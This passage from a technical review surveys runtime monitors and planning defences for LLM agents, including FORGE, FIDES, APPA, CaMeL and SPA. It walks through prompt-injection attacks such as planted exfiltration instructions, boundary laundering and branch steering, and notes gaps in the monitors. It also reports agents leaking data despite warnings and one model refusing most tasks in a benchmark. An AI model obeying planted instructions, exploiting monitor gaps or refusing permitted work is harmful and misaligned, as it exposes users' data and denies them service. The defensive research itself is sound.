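FORGE's retail policy for tau2-bench includes several rules on the sequence of actions. The agent must authenticate the customer before most other calls and read an order's details before changing it. The policy locks an order against further changes after a cancellation, return, exchange or change of items, but only if that action succeeded. These locks accounted for 15 of the 153 retail calls that FORGE blocked.

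Like its predecessor, tau2-bench can give full marks to runs that break such rules. In 17 of 1,368 retail runs without FORGE, the agent looked up product information before authentication, and 13 of those 17 runs still got full marks.

Palumbo and colleagues also tested an approval rule on MALADE, a system in which five agents assess whether a class of drugs affects a health outcome. The rule requires an agent to obtain approval in the current session before it queries the US Food and Drug Administration's database of drug labels. The agents made 40 unapproved queries in 15 runs without FORGE and none in 15 runs with it. All the answers were correct with and without FORGE. The average run took 67.3 seconds with FORGE instead of 59.4, because agents usually tried the query, received a refusal, obtained approval and tried again. The refusal told them to keep requesting approval until they got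 it, so the experiment tested whether FORGE enforces the order of steps and doesn't show that the approvals involved real scrutiny.

The most elaborate ordering rule in the paper applies to a coding agent in VS Code Copilot Chat that can edit files, run commands and push code to a shared repository. A developer can easily undo a mistake in local files, but other systems may start using pushed code immediately. FORGE therefore blocks a push until two scans have passed after every recent edit, one for exposed passwords and keys and one for security flaws in the code. If the agent has edited the list of outside packages, a third scan must check them for known vulnerabilities.

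In the paper's walkthrough, a user asks the agent to add a search function to a small web service. The agent writes code that inserts the search text directly into a database query, which allows SQL injection. The unit tests pass because none of them covers injection. When the agent tries to push, FORGE finds an edit with no passing scan after it, blocks the push and names the scan to run. That scan finds the flaw. The agent rewrites the query, both scans pass and the push goes through.

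FORGE uses its event graph, a record of which events may have influenced later ones, to check that each edit came before a passing scan. This helps when edits and scans run in parallel, because a scan that finishes after an edit may have started before that edit. For an agent that does one thing at a time, it would be enough to keep a flag for each scan, set when the scan passes and cleared by any new edit.

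With only the push rule, an agent could make many edits and discover only at the end that an early one was faulty. A second rule therefore blocks further edits once the unscanned changes exceed 1,000 lines. Palumbo and colleagues chose that number for the demonstration and expect larger projects to need a different one.

The paper reports no success rates for the coding agent, so the case shows how such a rule can work but not how reliably. A flaw that the scanner misses will also get past FORGE. Palumbo and colleagues argue that prompt injection can't bypass the rule, because it depends on the scanner's output instead of the model's judgment. But the published rule treats a code scan as passed if its output contains the letters "PASS". A failed scan that quoted a variable called DB_PASSWORD would apparently count as a pass. The rule would be safer if it checked a separate result field that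 never contains text from the code.

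## Rules on where data came from and where it may go

The shop can require its agent to verify a customer before emailing her, but that rule doesn't restrict what the email contains. The agent could verify one customer and then send her another customer's address. To prevent this, the monitor has to track where the information in each call may have come from.

### Labels for trust and secrecy

Monitors usually track this with taint labels, the same kind of mark that ActPlane attaches to processes and files in the kernel. In an agent, the labels apply to pieces of text, such as a ticket or an order record. A trust label records whether an outsider could have written or altered the text, and a secrecy label records who may read it. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) traces the idea to Denning's 1976 work on controlling how information flows between security classes.

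Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present FIDES, a system from Microsoft that applies such labels to agents. When a text draws on several sources, FIDES gives it the most restrictive label of each kind. A summary of one trusted and one untrusted document is therefore untrusted. If Ann, Bob and Cho may read one document, and Bob, Cho and Dee may read another, only Bob and Cho may read a text that draws on both. For a model that has received the messages *m*₁ to *m*ₙ, the rule is

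ℓ(output) = ℓ(*m*₁) ⊔ ℓ(*m*₂) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(*m*ₙ)

where ℓ is a label and ⊔ ("join") combines two labels into the least restrictive one that respects both.

The model's output gets the labels of everything in the context because nobody can reliably tell which parts influenced it. A sentence in a ticket might change which tool the model calls without any words from that sentence appearing in the call. Once the context includes untrusted text, everything the model writes counts as untrusted.

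FIDES then applies two basic rules. The agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the call is trusted. It may send information only to people allowed to read it. The second rule would keep planted text from causing a data leak, but it wouldn't stop the text from triggering a refund.

### An injected ticket and an outside email

Suppose an attacker writes to the shop about a broken grinder. In the last line of the ticket, the attacker tells the agent to look up another customer's order and email the delivery address to an outside mailbox. The shop blocks any outside email labeled both untrusted and secret.

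| Step | Label it adds | Labels on the model's context |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's instructions | None | Trusted, public |
| Read the ticket | Untrusted | Untrusted, public |
| Look up the other customer's order | Secret | Untrusted, secret |
| Propose an email to the outside mailbox | None | Untrusted, secret: the monitor blocks the email |

The monitor would block the email even if the model had encoded the address or translated it into another language, because the block doesn't depend on finding the address in the email.

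The ordinary refund described at the beginning produces the same labels. The agent reads a ticket, looks up an order and emails the customer, so the monitor would block the confirmation too. The shop can fix this by replacing the "secret" label with a list of permitted readers. The customer and the staff may read both her ticket and her order, so the agent may email her. If it then looks up someone else's order, only the staff may read everything in its context, and it can no longer email either customer.

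The trust rule causes a harder problem. Applied literally, it would block every refund the shop's agent tries to issue, because a refund is a consequential action and every refund begins with an untrusted ticket.

Labels also don't cover everything an outsider can infer from the agent's behavior. If the agent stops replying whenever a customer's record contains a fraud warning, the customer may work out that she is under suspicion, even though no call contained that information. Costa and colleagues accept this kind of leak because preventing it would mean forbidding almost any visible action after the agent reads something secret.

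### How FORGE reaches a verdict

FORGE, the monitor from Palumbo and colleagues that enforced the scans before a code push, can apply these rules across several agents. The paper first appeared in February 2026, when the system was called PCAS. *Before the Tool Call* describes that earlier version, so its figures differ from those in the current version.

FORGE records each message, tool call and tool result as a node in a graph. It draws an edge from one event to another if the first may have influenced the second. For example, every message in the model's context gets an edge to the model's reply, and every tool call gets an edge to its result. If two agents work on separate tickets at the same time and exchange nothing, no path connects their events, so an injected ticket read by one doesn't taint the other. A monitor that used a single time-ordered log might mix up the two agents' events.

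The policy consists of rules in Datalog, a query language designed for databases. The shop's rule on outside emails might look like this:

```
untrusted(E) :- ticket_text(E).
untrusted(E) :- influenced_by(E, D), untrusted(D).

secret(E) :- customer_record(E).
secret(E) :- influenced_by(E, D), secret(D).

deny(A) :- outside_email(A), untrusted(A), secret(A).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". The second line makes an event untrusted if an untrusted event may have influenced it. This rule is recursive because it uses "untrusted" to define "untrusted", so it can follow a chain of any length, such as the one from the ticket through the model's first reply and the order lookup to the email. Without recursion, whoever writes the rule would have to fix the maximum number of links in advance.

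When the agent proposes an action, FORGE holds it until the graph is up to date, then gives the Datalog engine facts about the action, the authenticated identity behind it and the relevant part of the graph. The engine derives everything that follows from these facts and the rules. It always finishes and gives the same answer for the same facts. As in Cedar, a denial overrides any permission, but whoever deploys FORGE chooses the default verdict.

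Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that no action the policy denies will run if two conditions hold. The first is complete mediation, meaning that every action must pass through FORGE. FORGE intercepts tool calls in several agent frameworks and web requests from two common Python libraries, but code that opens its own network connection can bypass it. The second is faithful observation, meaning that the facts FORGE receives must be accurate. An unnecessary edge may cause a false block, but a missing one can hide an attack. For example, if a developer forgot that customers can edit the name on their account, text an attacker planted in that field would reach the model without an untrusted label.

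Like Progent's, the guarantee also depends on a correct policy.

### Five trials with a planted instruction

Palumbo and colleagues tested these rules on an agent running GPT-4.1-mini, which could read classified files and send email. The user asked the agent to summarize a document about an outside company. The document ended with planted text disguised as a system update. This text claimed that the head of security had approved an audit and told the agent to email top-secret merger plans to an outside "auditor".

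When its only safeguard was a prompt warning it not to leak data, the agent sent the plans in all five trials. FORGE was tested in three configurations, with five trials each, and prevented the leak every time. In two configurations, the agent could read only files at or below its own clearance and email only people with at least that clearance. The third allowed all reads but, like the shop's rule, blocked outside emails influenced by both untrusted and sensitive data.

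The trial is very small. Even if the runs were independent, five runs without a leak would be consistent with a true leak rate of up to 45%. The result is more useful as a check that the software works as designed, since the guarantee comes from the design and not from the number of runs without a leak. The five leaks do show that this model ignored the warning when given this injection, but the researchers tried only one injection.

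The agent also completed the harmless task in every trial, but that task involved an internal report and an internal recipient, so the rule on outside emails never applied. The trials therefore don't show how often such a rule would block a legitimate email to a customer.

### AgentDojo and the cost of labels

AgentDojo, the benchmark that Shi and colleagues used to test Progent, provides better evidence on that drawback. It contains 97 legitimate user tasks, such as paying a bill or arranging a meeting, and pairs each with the attacks written for the same setting, such as banking or travel. It checks separately whether the user's task and the attacker's goal succeeded.

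Palumbo and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o and an attack that names the tools the agent should call. They made five passes, each with 97 ordinary runs and 949 attacked ones. In the results below, the software also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which is itself a simple defence.

| Added defence | Attack success | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
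|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| Remove tools the task doesn't seem to need | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE with provenance rules | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |
| FORGE with FIDES-style labels | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |

The provenance rules check where individual arguments came from. The FIDES-style policy checks the labels on the whole context, and it blocked more than half of the legitimate work the agent could otherwise do.

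The two FORGE policies were about equally secure. AgentDojo counts some attacks as successful when the agent attempts the calls, even if the monitor blocks them. Without those cases, the attack success rates fall to 0.2% for provenance rules and 0.3% for labels. In all remaining cases, the agent's final answer recommended the attacker's hotel. FORGE checked tool calls and didn't examine that text.

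Removing unnecessary tools kept most of the agent's usefulness, but it would do little to prevent bad refunds, because a refund agent always needs its refund tool.

GPT-4o is also an old model. When Arseny Kravchenko and colleagues tested a later system called APPA, they left out AgentDojo partly because current models resisted its planted instructions even without a defence. The security benefit in the table would probably be smaller today, at least against these attacks. The lost utility may not shrink as much, because the rules block calls whether or not anyone is attacking.

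### Why the labels accumulate

Each new source can only make the context's labels more restrictive. Reading a trusted document after an untrusted one doesn't make the context trusted again. After enough reading, the context is untrusted and hardly anyone may receive what it contains, so the monitor blocks almost every important action. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion, and other researchers call it label creep.

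*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar et al., 2026) shows how quickly restrictions add up in a catalogue of 32 tools governed by 16 security policies. The system's stricter mode requires every tool to have clearance for the most sensitive data in the session. In that mode, 79.2% of policy pairs and 95.5% of triples were incompatible. A looser mode, which mainly restricts sending data outside the organisation, still blocked 42.5% of pairs and 60.5% of triples. Many of these combinations may never occur in real work, so the figures don't directly measure how many tasks would fail.

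Some of the blocking is unnecessary because the untrusted text had no effect. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) reports that in 140 test scenarios where the tracked data did not influence the final action, FIDES raised 94 false alarms and the paper's own tracker raised one. FIDES also missed 23 of 40 cases in which data did affect the agent's choice of action. This is surprising because FIDES passes every label on to the model's output, so the comparison may depend on how the researchers set it up.

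*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) varied the number of agents and the allocation of tools in a simulator. Both choices substantially affected how labels spread, but no design completely prevented the loss of utility. The paper concludes that systems need declassification, a controlled way to remove a label, as well as good design.

### Hiding untrusted text from the model

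FIDES keeps some labels from reaching the context. When a tool returns text that would make the context less trusted, FIDES stores the text and gives the model a placeholder. The model can pass the placeholder to another tool without reading the stored text.

Suppose the shop's agent has to forward a complaint to the warehouse. The model receives a placeholder such as `ticket_7.body` instead of the complaint's text, and calls the email tool with the warehouse's address and that placeholder. The software inserts the complaint just before it sends the email. The complaint is still untrusted, but the decision to send it and the choice of recipient are not, because text planted in the complaint could not influence either.

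This doesn't work if the next step depends on the complaint's content. The model can then send a question to a second model that reads the hidden text but has no tools. FIDES can restrict the answer to a fixed format, such as yes or no. If the question is whether the customer reports damage, planted text can at most flip the answer. A policy may allow this much influence, even before a refund. An attacker could still cause a false "yes", but a dishonest customer could do the same by lying about the grinder.

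Costa and colleagues tested hiding on AgentDojo, also with GPT-4o. Averaged across the four settings, an ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks without label checks and 42% with them. FIDES, with its checks on, completed 50%, a gain of 8 percentage points. The gain was 16 points with o1, a reasoning model that handled the placeholders better. GPT-4o sometimes confused the placeholders' names, and in the travel setting it completed 41% of tasks with FIDES, compared with 73% for the ordinary agent with label checks. These tests didn't include the restriction to fixed answer formats, which the researchers considered unnecessary for most of the benchmark.

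With the checks on, no attack that violated the policies succeeded. But the labels had an unrealistic advantage, because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it. The labels therefore covered every place where an attack could appear in the test. A shop would have to work out for itself which fields an outsider can change.

Some tasks failed because the rules worked as intended. In the banking tests, the user sometimes asked the agent to read a bill or a letter and follow its instructions. The trust rule forbids this, and hiding the text doesn't help when the user wants the agent to obey it.

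### Checking the origin of each argument

FORGE's provenance rules handle untrusted context by checking the parts of each call separately. If the context is tainted, a payment or message may go only to a destination that appears in the user's request or in a trusted record. For consequential actions such as deletions, the user must also have asked for that kind of action, and usually for that specific target.

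This becomes complicated when the user describes the target without naming it. If someone asks the agent to delete the largest file, the file's name comes from a listing that may also include files an attacker wants deleted. FORGE therefore finds the largest file in the listing itself and compares it with the agent's choice. An agent could get around this check by searching for a single file, which would then be the largest in the results, so FORGE blocks the deletion if the largest file in any listing in the context is a different one.

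In the AgentDojo results, these rules allowed nearly twice as many legitimate tasks as the FIDES-style policy, with about the same security. The share of legitimate tasks completed was still 21 percentage points lower than with no enforcement. Someone also has to write a rule for each way a user might describe a target. In one travel task, the user asked for the highest-rated hotel within a budget, and planted text told the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris for the same dates. The rules didn't check price or rating, and three such bookings went through in the runs where the software did not repeat the user's request.

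The shop can't copy these rules exactly, because in AgentDojo the user is trustworthy and the attacks come from third parties. The shop's customer writes the ticket and may be the attacker, so an email address in a ticket shouldn't count as authorised. The shop would use its own records instead. After reading an untrusted ticket, the agent could still refund the order linked to that ticket and send an email to the address on file.

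Other rules depend on what a message reveals. Palumbo and colleagues describe a personal assistant that held a man's private messages. His manager's agent asked it when he was free, and the assistant's first draft mentioned doctor's appointments and stress at work. A rule that uses a language model blocked the draft because the draft gave reasons for his absences. The assistant then rewrote it without access to the private messages, so it could remove details but not look up new ones. The manager's agent received only the times. Palumbo and colleagues report no error rate for this rule and warn that it might miss a cleverly worded disclosure.

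### Recovering from a block in APPA

Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, concentrate on what an agent can do after its labels have become too restrictive. They prove that if a call fails because the context is untrusted, or because a recipient may not read the data, no amount of further reading can fix it. APPA therefore tells the agent which approved steps could:

- It can obtain approval for one exact call. The approval may come from a fixed rule, a person or another model, and it leaves the labels unchanged, so the next call needs its own.
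- It can run the data through an approved program, for instance one that removes personal details, and use the cleaned version under a less restrictive label.
- It can open a child branch, a temporary copy of the conversation that reads the untrusted material and returns only a few fixed fields. The main conversation never receives the text.

In the paper's example, a support agent processes a page from a public issue tracker by opening a child branch that may return only a ticket number, a severity level and a component name. The branch takes on the untrusted label, so the agent can still update the company's database. When the agent later tries to refund a customer, APPA reports that a manager's approval is missing, and the agent obtains one that covers only that refund. Text planted in the page could still make the branch return the wrong severity level, so the company has to decide whether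 to trust the returned values.

Before a call runs, APPA also checks the labels it would produce. Suppose a tool reads a confidential ledger and emails it in one step. A monitor that checked only the current labels would allow the call, because the agent hasn't read anything confidential yet.

Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with three models from 2026 on two benchmarks. The agents completed between 64.2% and 76.7% of tasks on AgentThreatBench, which covers attacks such as poisoned memory. They completed between 87% and 91% on Bench-Corp, a set of 20 long office tasks designed to be difficult for systems whose labels accumulate. No attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs, while 30% or more succeeded in unprotected runs on Bench-Corp. The protected runs reuse only 44 task designs, so they are weaker evidence than 1,320 independent tests would be.

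Much of the completed work depends on the recovery steps. One model completed 88% of the Bench-Corp tasks with the full system, 56.5% without child branches, and 35% without APPA's recovery guidance. No attack succeeded against any of these versions.

APPA also outperformed two configurations based on FIDES on Bench-Corp, but that comparison is less informative because the FIDES policies didn't include several restrictions that the tasks tested, such as exact recipients and required approvals. On AgentThreatBench, one FIDES configuration completed more tasks than APPA with one of the models, mostly because it didn't check a route through the agent's memory. The paper's corresponding author is at the company Archestra, and independent tests would make the results more convincing.

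### Tracking data inside a database

Labels on whole tool results are especially crude when an agent queries a database. If the shop's agent calculates the average refund from 10,000 customers' orders, the label rule would make that average as secret as all of those customers' records combined, although it reveals almost nothing about any one customer.

DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, has developed data flow control, which applies rules to the individual database rows behind each result. One such rule might allow a statistic to leave the company only if it combines data from at least a set number of people. A rule can also require new data to come from real records. If the shop paid refunds from a database table, it could write:

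```
SOURCE REQUIRED orders SINK refunds
CONSTRAINT refunds.order_id = orders.id
       and refunds.amount <= orders.amount_paid
ON FAIL KILL
```

Every query that adds a refund would have to read the matching order, and the refund couldn't exceed the price. If the agent copied an order number and an amount from the ticket without reading the orders table, the software would reject the whole query. A policy author can instead have it remove only the rows that break the rule.

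*Agentic Data Environments* (2026) reports that recording which rows contributed to every result can make a query more than 10,000 times slower. Data flow control instead rewrites the agent's query so that the database checks the rule while it computes the answer. In DAPLab's example, a query that took 100 milliseconds without the rule took 100.11 milliseconds with it. *Data Flow Control* (2026) reports close to zero overhead on five database engines.

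DAPLab also tested whether a language model could do the checking. It gave two models a tax rule that allows only half of a meal's cost as a deduction, together with a query and its results. Five of the ten queries in each setting broke the rule. Neither model got more than half of the answers right in any setting, and GPT-5.5 got half right by rejecting every query, which would make it useless to the shop as a checker. The test covered only one rule and a handful of queries, and DAPLab was promoting its own alternative.

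The published version of data flow control protects one query at a time. If an agent copies receipts into a temporary table and later creates expenses from that table, the rule on receipts no longer applies. The published version also doesn't follow data from one tool call to the next. *Environment Steering* (2026) extends the method to an agent's actions and adds a response that explains the violation to the agent and lets it try again.

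## Fixing the permitted steps before execution starts

The monitors described so far check each action after the model proposes it. By then the model may have read a planted instruction, which is why label rules block so much legitimate work. A developer can avoid this by having the model write out all the steps before it reads anything an outsider could have changed. Software then carries out only those steps.

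### Control-flow integrity

The idea comes from the security of ordinary programs. A running program jumps from one piece of code to another, and it reads some of the destinations from memory. An attacker who can overwrite one of those destinations, for example by sending a web server more text than it has room for, can make the program jump wherever the attacker likes. Control-flow integrity prevents this. The developer's tools work out the permitted jumps in advance, and the program checks each jump against them as it runs. An attacker can still supply data but can't make the program take a jump that isn't permitted.

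*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) applies the same definition to agents. It defines a control-flow plan as a program that determines which tools run, and in what order, for any results the tools might return. An agent has control-flow integrity if it never leaves a plan based on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as the tools' descriptions. Untrusted data can determine which of the plan's branches the agent takes but can't add a branch. This is stricter than the state machine for refunds, which blocks calls in the wrong order but lets the model choose the next call.

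### One refund as a program

The shop can't treat the ticket as the trusted request, because the customer writes it. The planning model instead receives an instruction from the shop to handle ticket 812, along with the refund policy and the descriptions of the tools. It might write this:

```
ticket = read_ticket(812)
claim  = ask_reader(ticket.text,
           "Which order is this about, and does the customer
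            want a refund for a damaged item?",
           format = {order_number, damage_refund: yes or no})
order  = look_up_order(claim.order_number)

if claim.damage_refund = yes and verify_customer(ticket.account) succeeds:
    if order.amount_paid > 100:
        if request_approval(order.number, order.amount_paid) is refused:
            stop
    issue_refund(order.number, order.amount_paid)
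    send_email(ticket.account, "We have refunded your order.")
else:
    send_email(ticket.account, "A colleague will contact you.")
```

The `ask_reader` step uses a second model without tools, as FIDES does, and restricts that model's answer to the given format. The planning model never receives the ticket or the answer.

Suppose the ticket ends with an instruction to email the shop's customer list to an outside address. In an ordinary agent, the model that reads this line also chooses the next call. Here, only the reader sees the line, and it can return only an order number and a yes or no. The attack fails because no step in the program collects the customer list, and both emails have fixed text and go to the customer's own account.

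A false order number is harder to stop. Suppose a customer's $40 teapot arrived cracked, but the ticket gives the number of the same customer's $95 order, which arrived intact. The reader returns that number, and the program looks up the order, verifies the customer and refunds $95. Every call is in the plan and runs in the right sequence. The customer has supplied a wrong value instead of an instruction, and the plan does not check values.

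The shop therefore still needs a rule on the refund's arguments, such as the earlier check that the order number matches the order linked to the ticket. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) generalises this requirement by letting a value from untrusted text fill a protected argument only after trusted code has validated it. The approval covers only that argument, so the ticket could supply an order number but couldn't also set the amount or mark the refund as approved. In 400 test runs with a coding agent, no unauthorised action got through, and the agent safely completed 231 of the tasks.

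### CaMeL

Simon Willison proposed dividing the work between two models in 2023. One has the tools but never reads untrusted text, while the other reads the text but has no tools. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, implements this division with generated code:

1. A planning model receives the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a Python program for the task.
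2. An interpreter runs the program. It stores each tool's result in a variable, which the planning model can't read.
3. When the program needs to extract something from free text, the interpreter calls a quarantined model, which has no tools.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from, who may receive it and which earlier values it depends on.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against the data rules for that tool. One rule might forbid emailing private data to anyone who isn't allowed to read it.

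The records serve the same purpose as taint labels but apply to individual variables instead of the model's whole context, so one untrusted document doesn't taint everything that follows.

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to almost zero while the agent still completed many tasks. According to Qu and colleagues, CaMeL fully controls whose instructions the agent follows and where data may go. It doesn't protect the paper-reviewing agent from planted praise, and it assumes that the tools do only what is in their descriptions.

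A planned step can also leak data. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) gives the example of EchoLeak, an attack that sends out secret data in the address of an image. The plan would request an image anyway, so the leak involves no extra action.

CaMeL's interpreter also has a known flaw. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite work by Garby and colleagues showing that it can miss a condition's influence when the program skips the branch that depends on it. For example, a program might set `vip` to "no" and change it to "yes" if the ticket contains a claim of VIP status. If it doesn't, the interpreter may label `vip` as trusted, even though its value depended on the ticket.

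### When one agent instructs another

Many applications use several agents, with one calling the others as tools. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that protecting each agent with CaMeL doesn't protect the whole system. They built a system with an orchestrator, an agent that queries a database and an agent that sends notifications, all running CaMeL with GPT-5.2. The user asked it to send a summary of all job applicants to Julie on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to email the applicants' data to an outside address.

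The first two agents followed their plans. The orchestrator's program then put the summary in the text of its request to the notification agent. That agent's planning model treats any text from its caller as the user's instruction, so it treated the planted line as trusted and wrote a program with an extra step that emailed the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request that one agent sends another into a message and a set of variables. The receiving agent's planning model can read the message but not the variables, which hold anything derived from tool results. The program it writes can still use the variables at run time. The interpreter enforces this split by ensuring that no message depends on a tool result. It also passes on the record of each variable's origin, so data rules can apply across agents.

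The researchers tested this on MultiAgentDojo, a version of AgentDojo that distributes the tools among several agents. Across five models, with 949 attacked runs per model, attacks succeeded in an average of 12.9% of runs without CaMeL and 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent. None succeeded with multi-CaMeL. All attacks that got past individual CaMeL agents used boundary laundering.

The benefit varied greatly between models. Without CaMeL, 36.1% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and none against GPT-5.5, so the test can't show any security benefit for GPT-5.5. Because the researchers left out CaMeL's data rules, the results measure only the protection from fixed plans.

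### Plans that use stored results

An agent with a memory can also carry an attack from one request to the next. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and keep its details, and on Tuesday to pay it. An attacker has put a false payment account in the invoice. If Tuesday's planning model reads the stored invoice, any instruction planted there has a second chance to influence the agent. If the model doesn't read it, a sensible plan to retrieve and pay the invoice still sends the money to the attacker.

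SPA calls the planning model once per request. A plan can contain only six kinds of step: retrieve a stored result, call a tool, have a quarantined model process text, show something to the user, branch, or loop. Because the steps can't contain arbitrary code, a checker can trace every value through the plan before anything runs, including both sides of each branch. The checker labels values for trust and secrecy, and rejects the whole plan if, for example, an untrusted account number would reach a payment tool that requires trusted input.

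Stored results keep their labels. Later planning models receive only a description of each result, such as its format and what it represents, and the software retrieves the contents when the plan runs.

Girrens and Wang tested SPA with GPT-5.4-nano on AgentDojo and on a version that spreads each task over several requests.

| Test | Label checks | Tasks completed, no attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
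| AgentDojo | Off | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| AgentDojo | On | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Several requests | Off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Several requests | On | 35.3% | 0.2% |

Few attacks succeeded even with the label checks off, although the tests included no ordinary agent for comparison. On plain AgentDojo, four of 949 attacks succeeded without the checks. Turning the checks on stopped all four, but also kept the agent from completing nearly half of the tasks it could otherwise complete. These results probably understate the value of the checks, since the attacks mainly used planted instructions, which the fixed plan already handles. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that they barely tested poisoned memory.

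Hiding the contents of stored results did less harm. When a later request needed a result that an earlier one had stored, its plan retrieved that result 95.4% of the time without label checks and 89.9% with them. Letting the planning model read the contents raised the share of tasks completed only from 62.5% to 65.9%.

### Compiling a business procedure into a graph

An organisation that handles the same kind of case every day can turn its written procedure into a graph once and run every case through it, instead of making a new plan each time. *STAGE* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, which the bank BMO is evaluating in an internal pilot.

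A language model first divides the policy into small tasks and works out the permitted transitions between them. Software checks the resulting graph, people review it, and the bank then freezes it. Each node contains one task, the part of the policy that applies to it, the tools it may use and the required format of its result.

When a case arrives, a coordinator written in ordinary code gives the first task to a model. The coordinator checks the format of the result, saves the facts to a shared memory and follows a permitted transition to the next node. The model makes the judgment within each task but cannot change which tasks the procedure includes.

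Luo and colleagues compared STAGE with a single agent that received the whole policy. They used two tests based on the bank's procedures. Smart Dispute has 50 cases of disputed card payments and a graph of 26 nodes, and Paystub Fraud Detection has 51 cases and a graph of 25 nodes. A case counted as a success only if all three attempts succeeded.

| Test | Model | Single agent | STAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
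| Smart Dispute | GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.0% | 96.0% |
| Smart Dispute | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.0% | 90.0% |
| Smart Dispute | Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 24.0% | 70.0% |
| Paystub Fraud Detection | GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.6% | 68.6% |
| Paystub Fraud Detection | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.6% | 82.4% |
| Paystub Fraud Detection | Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 27.5% | 62.7% |

Part of this gain came from the fixed transitions. When the researchers let the model choose the next node in Smart Dispute, success fell from 96% to 84% for Luna and from 90% to 34% for Haiku. Giving every node the complete policy lowered success even more, to 64% for Luna and 16% for Haiku, so much of STAGE's advantage comes from giving the model less to read.

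The longest disputes show why a bank might care about the steps as well as the result. The single agent reached the correct outcome without attempting a forbidden action in 72% to 77% of those runs, but it never completed all the required steps. STAGE completed all the required steps and reached the correct outcome without attempting a forbidden action in 70% to 91%.

STAGE usually costs more to run. The average cost per dispute rose from 0.7 to 2.7 cents with Luna and from 3.6 to 20.9 cents with Haiku, but fell slightly with Nova. All the models were chosen for their low cost, so a stronger model might gain less from STAGE. The bank's cases are synthetic and private, so outsiders cannot repeat these two tests. Any mistake in the graph would affect every case that reaches it.

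The researchers didn't test STAGE against prompt injection, and its design offers only partial protection. The model at each node reads the case documents and can call that node's tools. Text planted in those documents could lead the model to a false finding, and the coordinator would then follow the wrong branch.

### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

A planning model can easily predict that paying the bill in a particular file takes two steps, reading the file and then sending the money. But if a checkout page requires a login first, the plan needs a step that the user never mentioned. Li and colleagues count only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as requiring this kind of planning during execution, so the benchmark on which CaMeL got its good results suits it unusually well.

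All 60 tasks in their own benchmark, AgentDyn, require it. CaMeL completed none of them with any model, according to *AutoDojo* (2026), which cites their results. No attack succeeded either, but that has little value when the agent can't complete any tasks. The set-up may explain some of the failure, since *AutoDojo* notes that CaMeL needs extensive policies for each set of tools.

The losses were smaller on MultiAgentDojo, where Peters-Gill and colleagues measured how many tasks the agents completed without an attack:

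| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

The row for Fable 5 covers only 45 tasks, because the model refused the other 52, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks.

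Most failures occurred because the program's steps had to be set before the data arrived. Peters-Gill and colleagues conclude that stronger models handle this better, and the table broadly supports them. The pattern was less clear on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, where multi-CaMeL reduced Fable 5's score from 88.4% to 67.9% but GPT-5.5's only from 87.5% to 79.5%. In some of those tasks, an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data from a nearby period instead. The calling agent's program had no step to check for this, so it used the wrong data.

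A planning model can prepare for more situations by adding branches. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tried this in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* with agents that operate a computer through its screen, where a plan has to allow for pop-ups, failed clicks and unexpected pages. Their plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 tool calls and 4 branches on AgentDojo.

The protected agent reportedly kept up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. This figure comes from 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had apparently solved without protection, with a task counted as solved if any of five attempts worked. On the first attempt, the protected agent solved 28.4%.

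A plan with more branches also gives an attacker more branches to exploit. Foerster and colleagues disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice. The plan included a step for dismissing such notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement, which took it to the attacker's site. The researchers call this branch steering. It exploits the same weakness as the false order number, because the attacker supplies a false observation without changing the plan.

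The other option is to plan again after reading the data. But a new plan based on untrusted text is no more trustworthy than the text, so the system must limit the information that reaches the planning model. FIDES does this by planning one step at a time and hiding untrusted results from the model. In Foerster and colleagues' tests, that approach used 29.6 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, compared with 1.88 times for planning once.

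SPA does not allow replanning, even when a plan fails its checks, because repeated revisions could eventually produce an unsafe plan that passes. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* describes a blunter measure called a fence. By the time the agent first reads untrusted data, the fence has withdrawn every tool that an injection might call. A refund agent, for example, would lose its refund tool as soon as it read a ticket.

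The shop can avoid most replanning because refund tickets are usually similar. If a customer wants to exchange the grinder for a kettle, the program has no branch for that, so its last line passes the ticket to a colleague. This takes up staff time, but the shop can add a branch if the same request keeps arriving.

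## Detecting unusual behaviour with learned profiles and model judges

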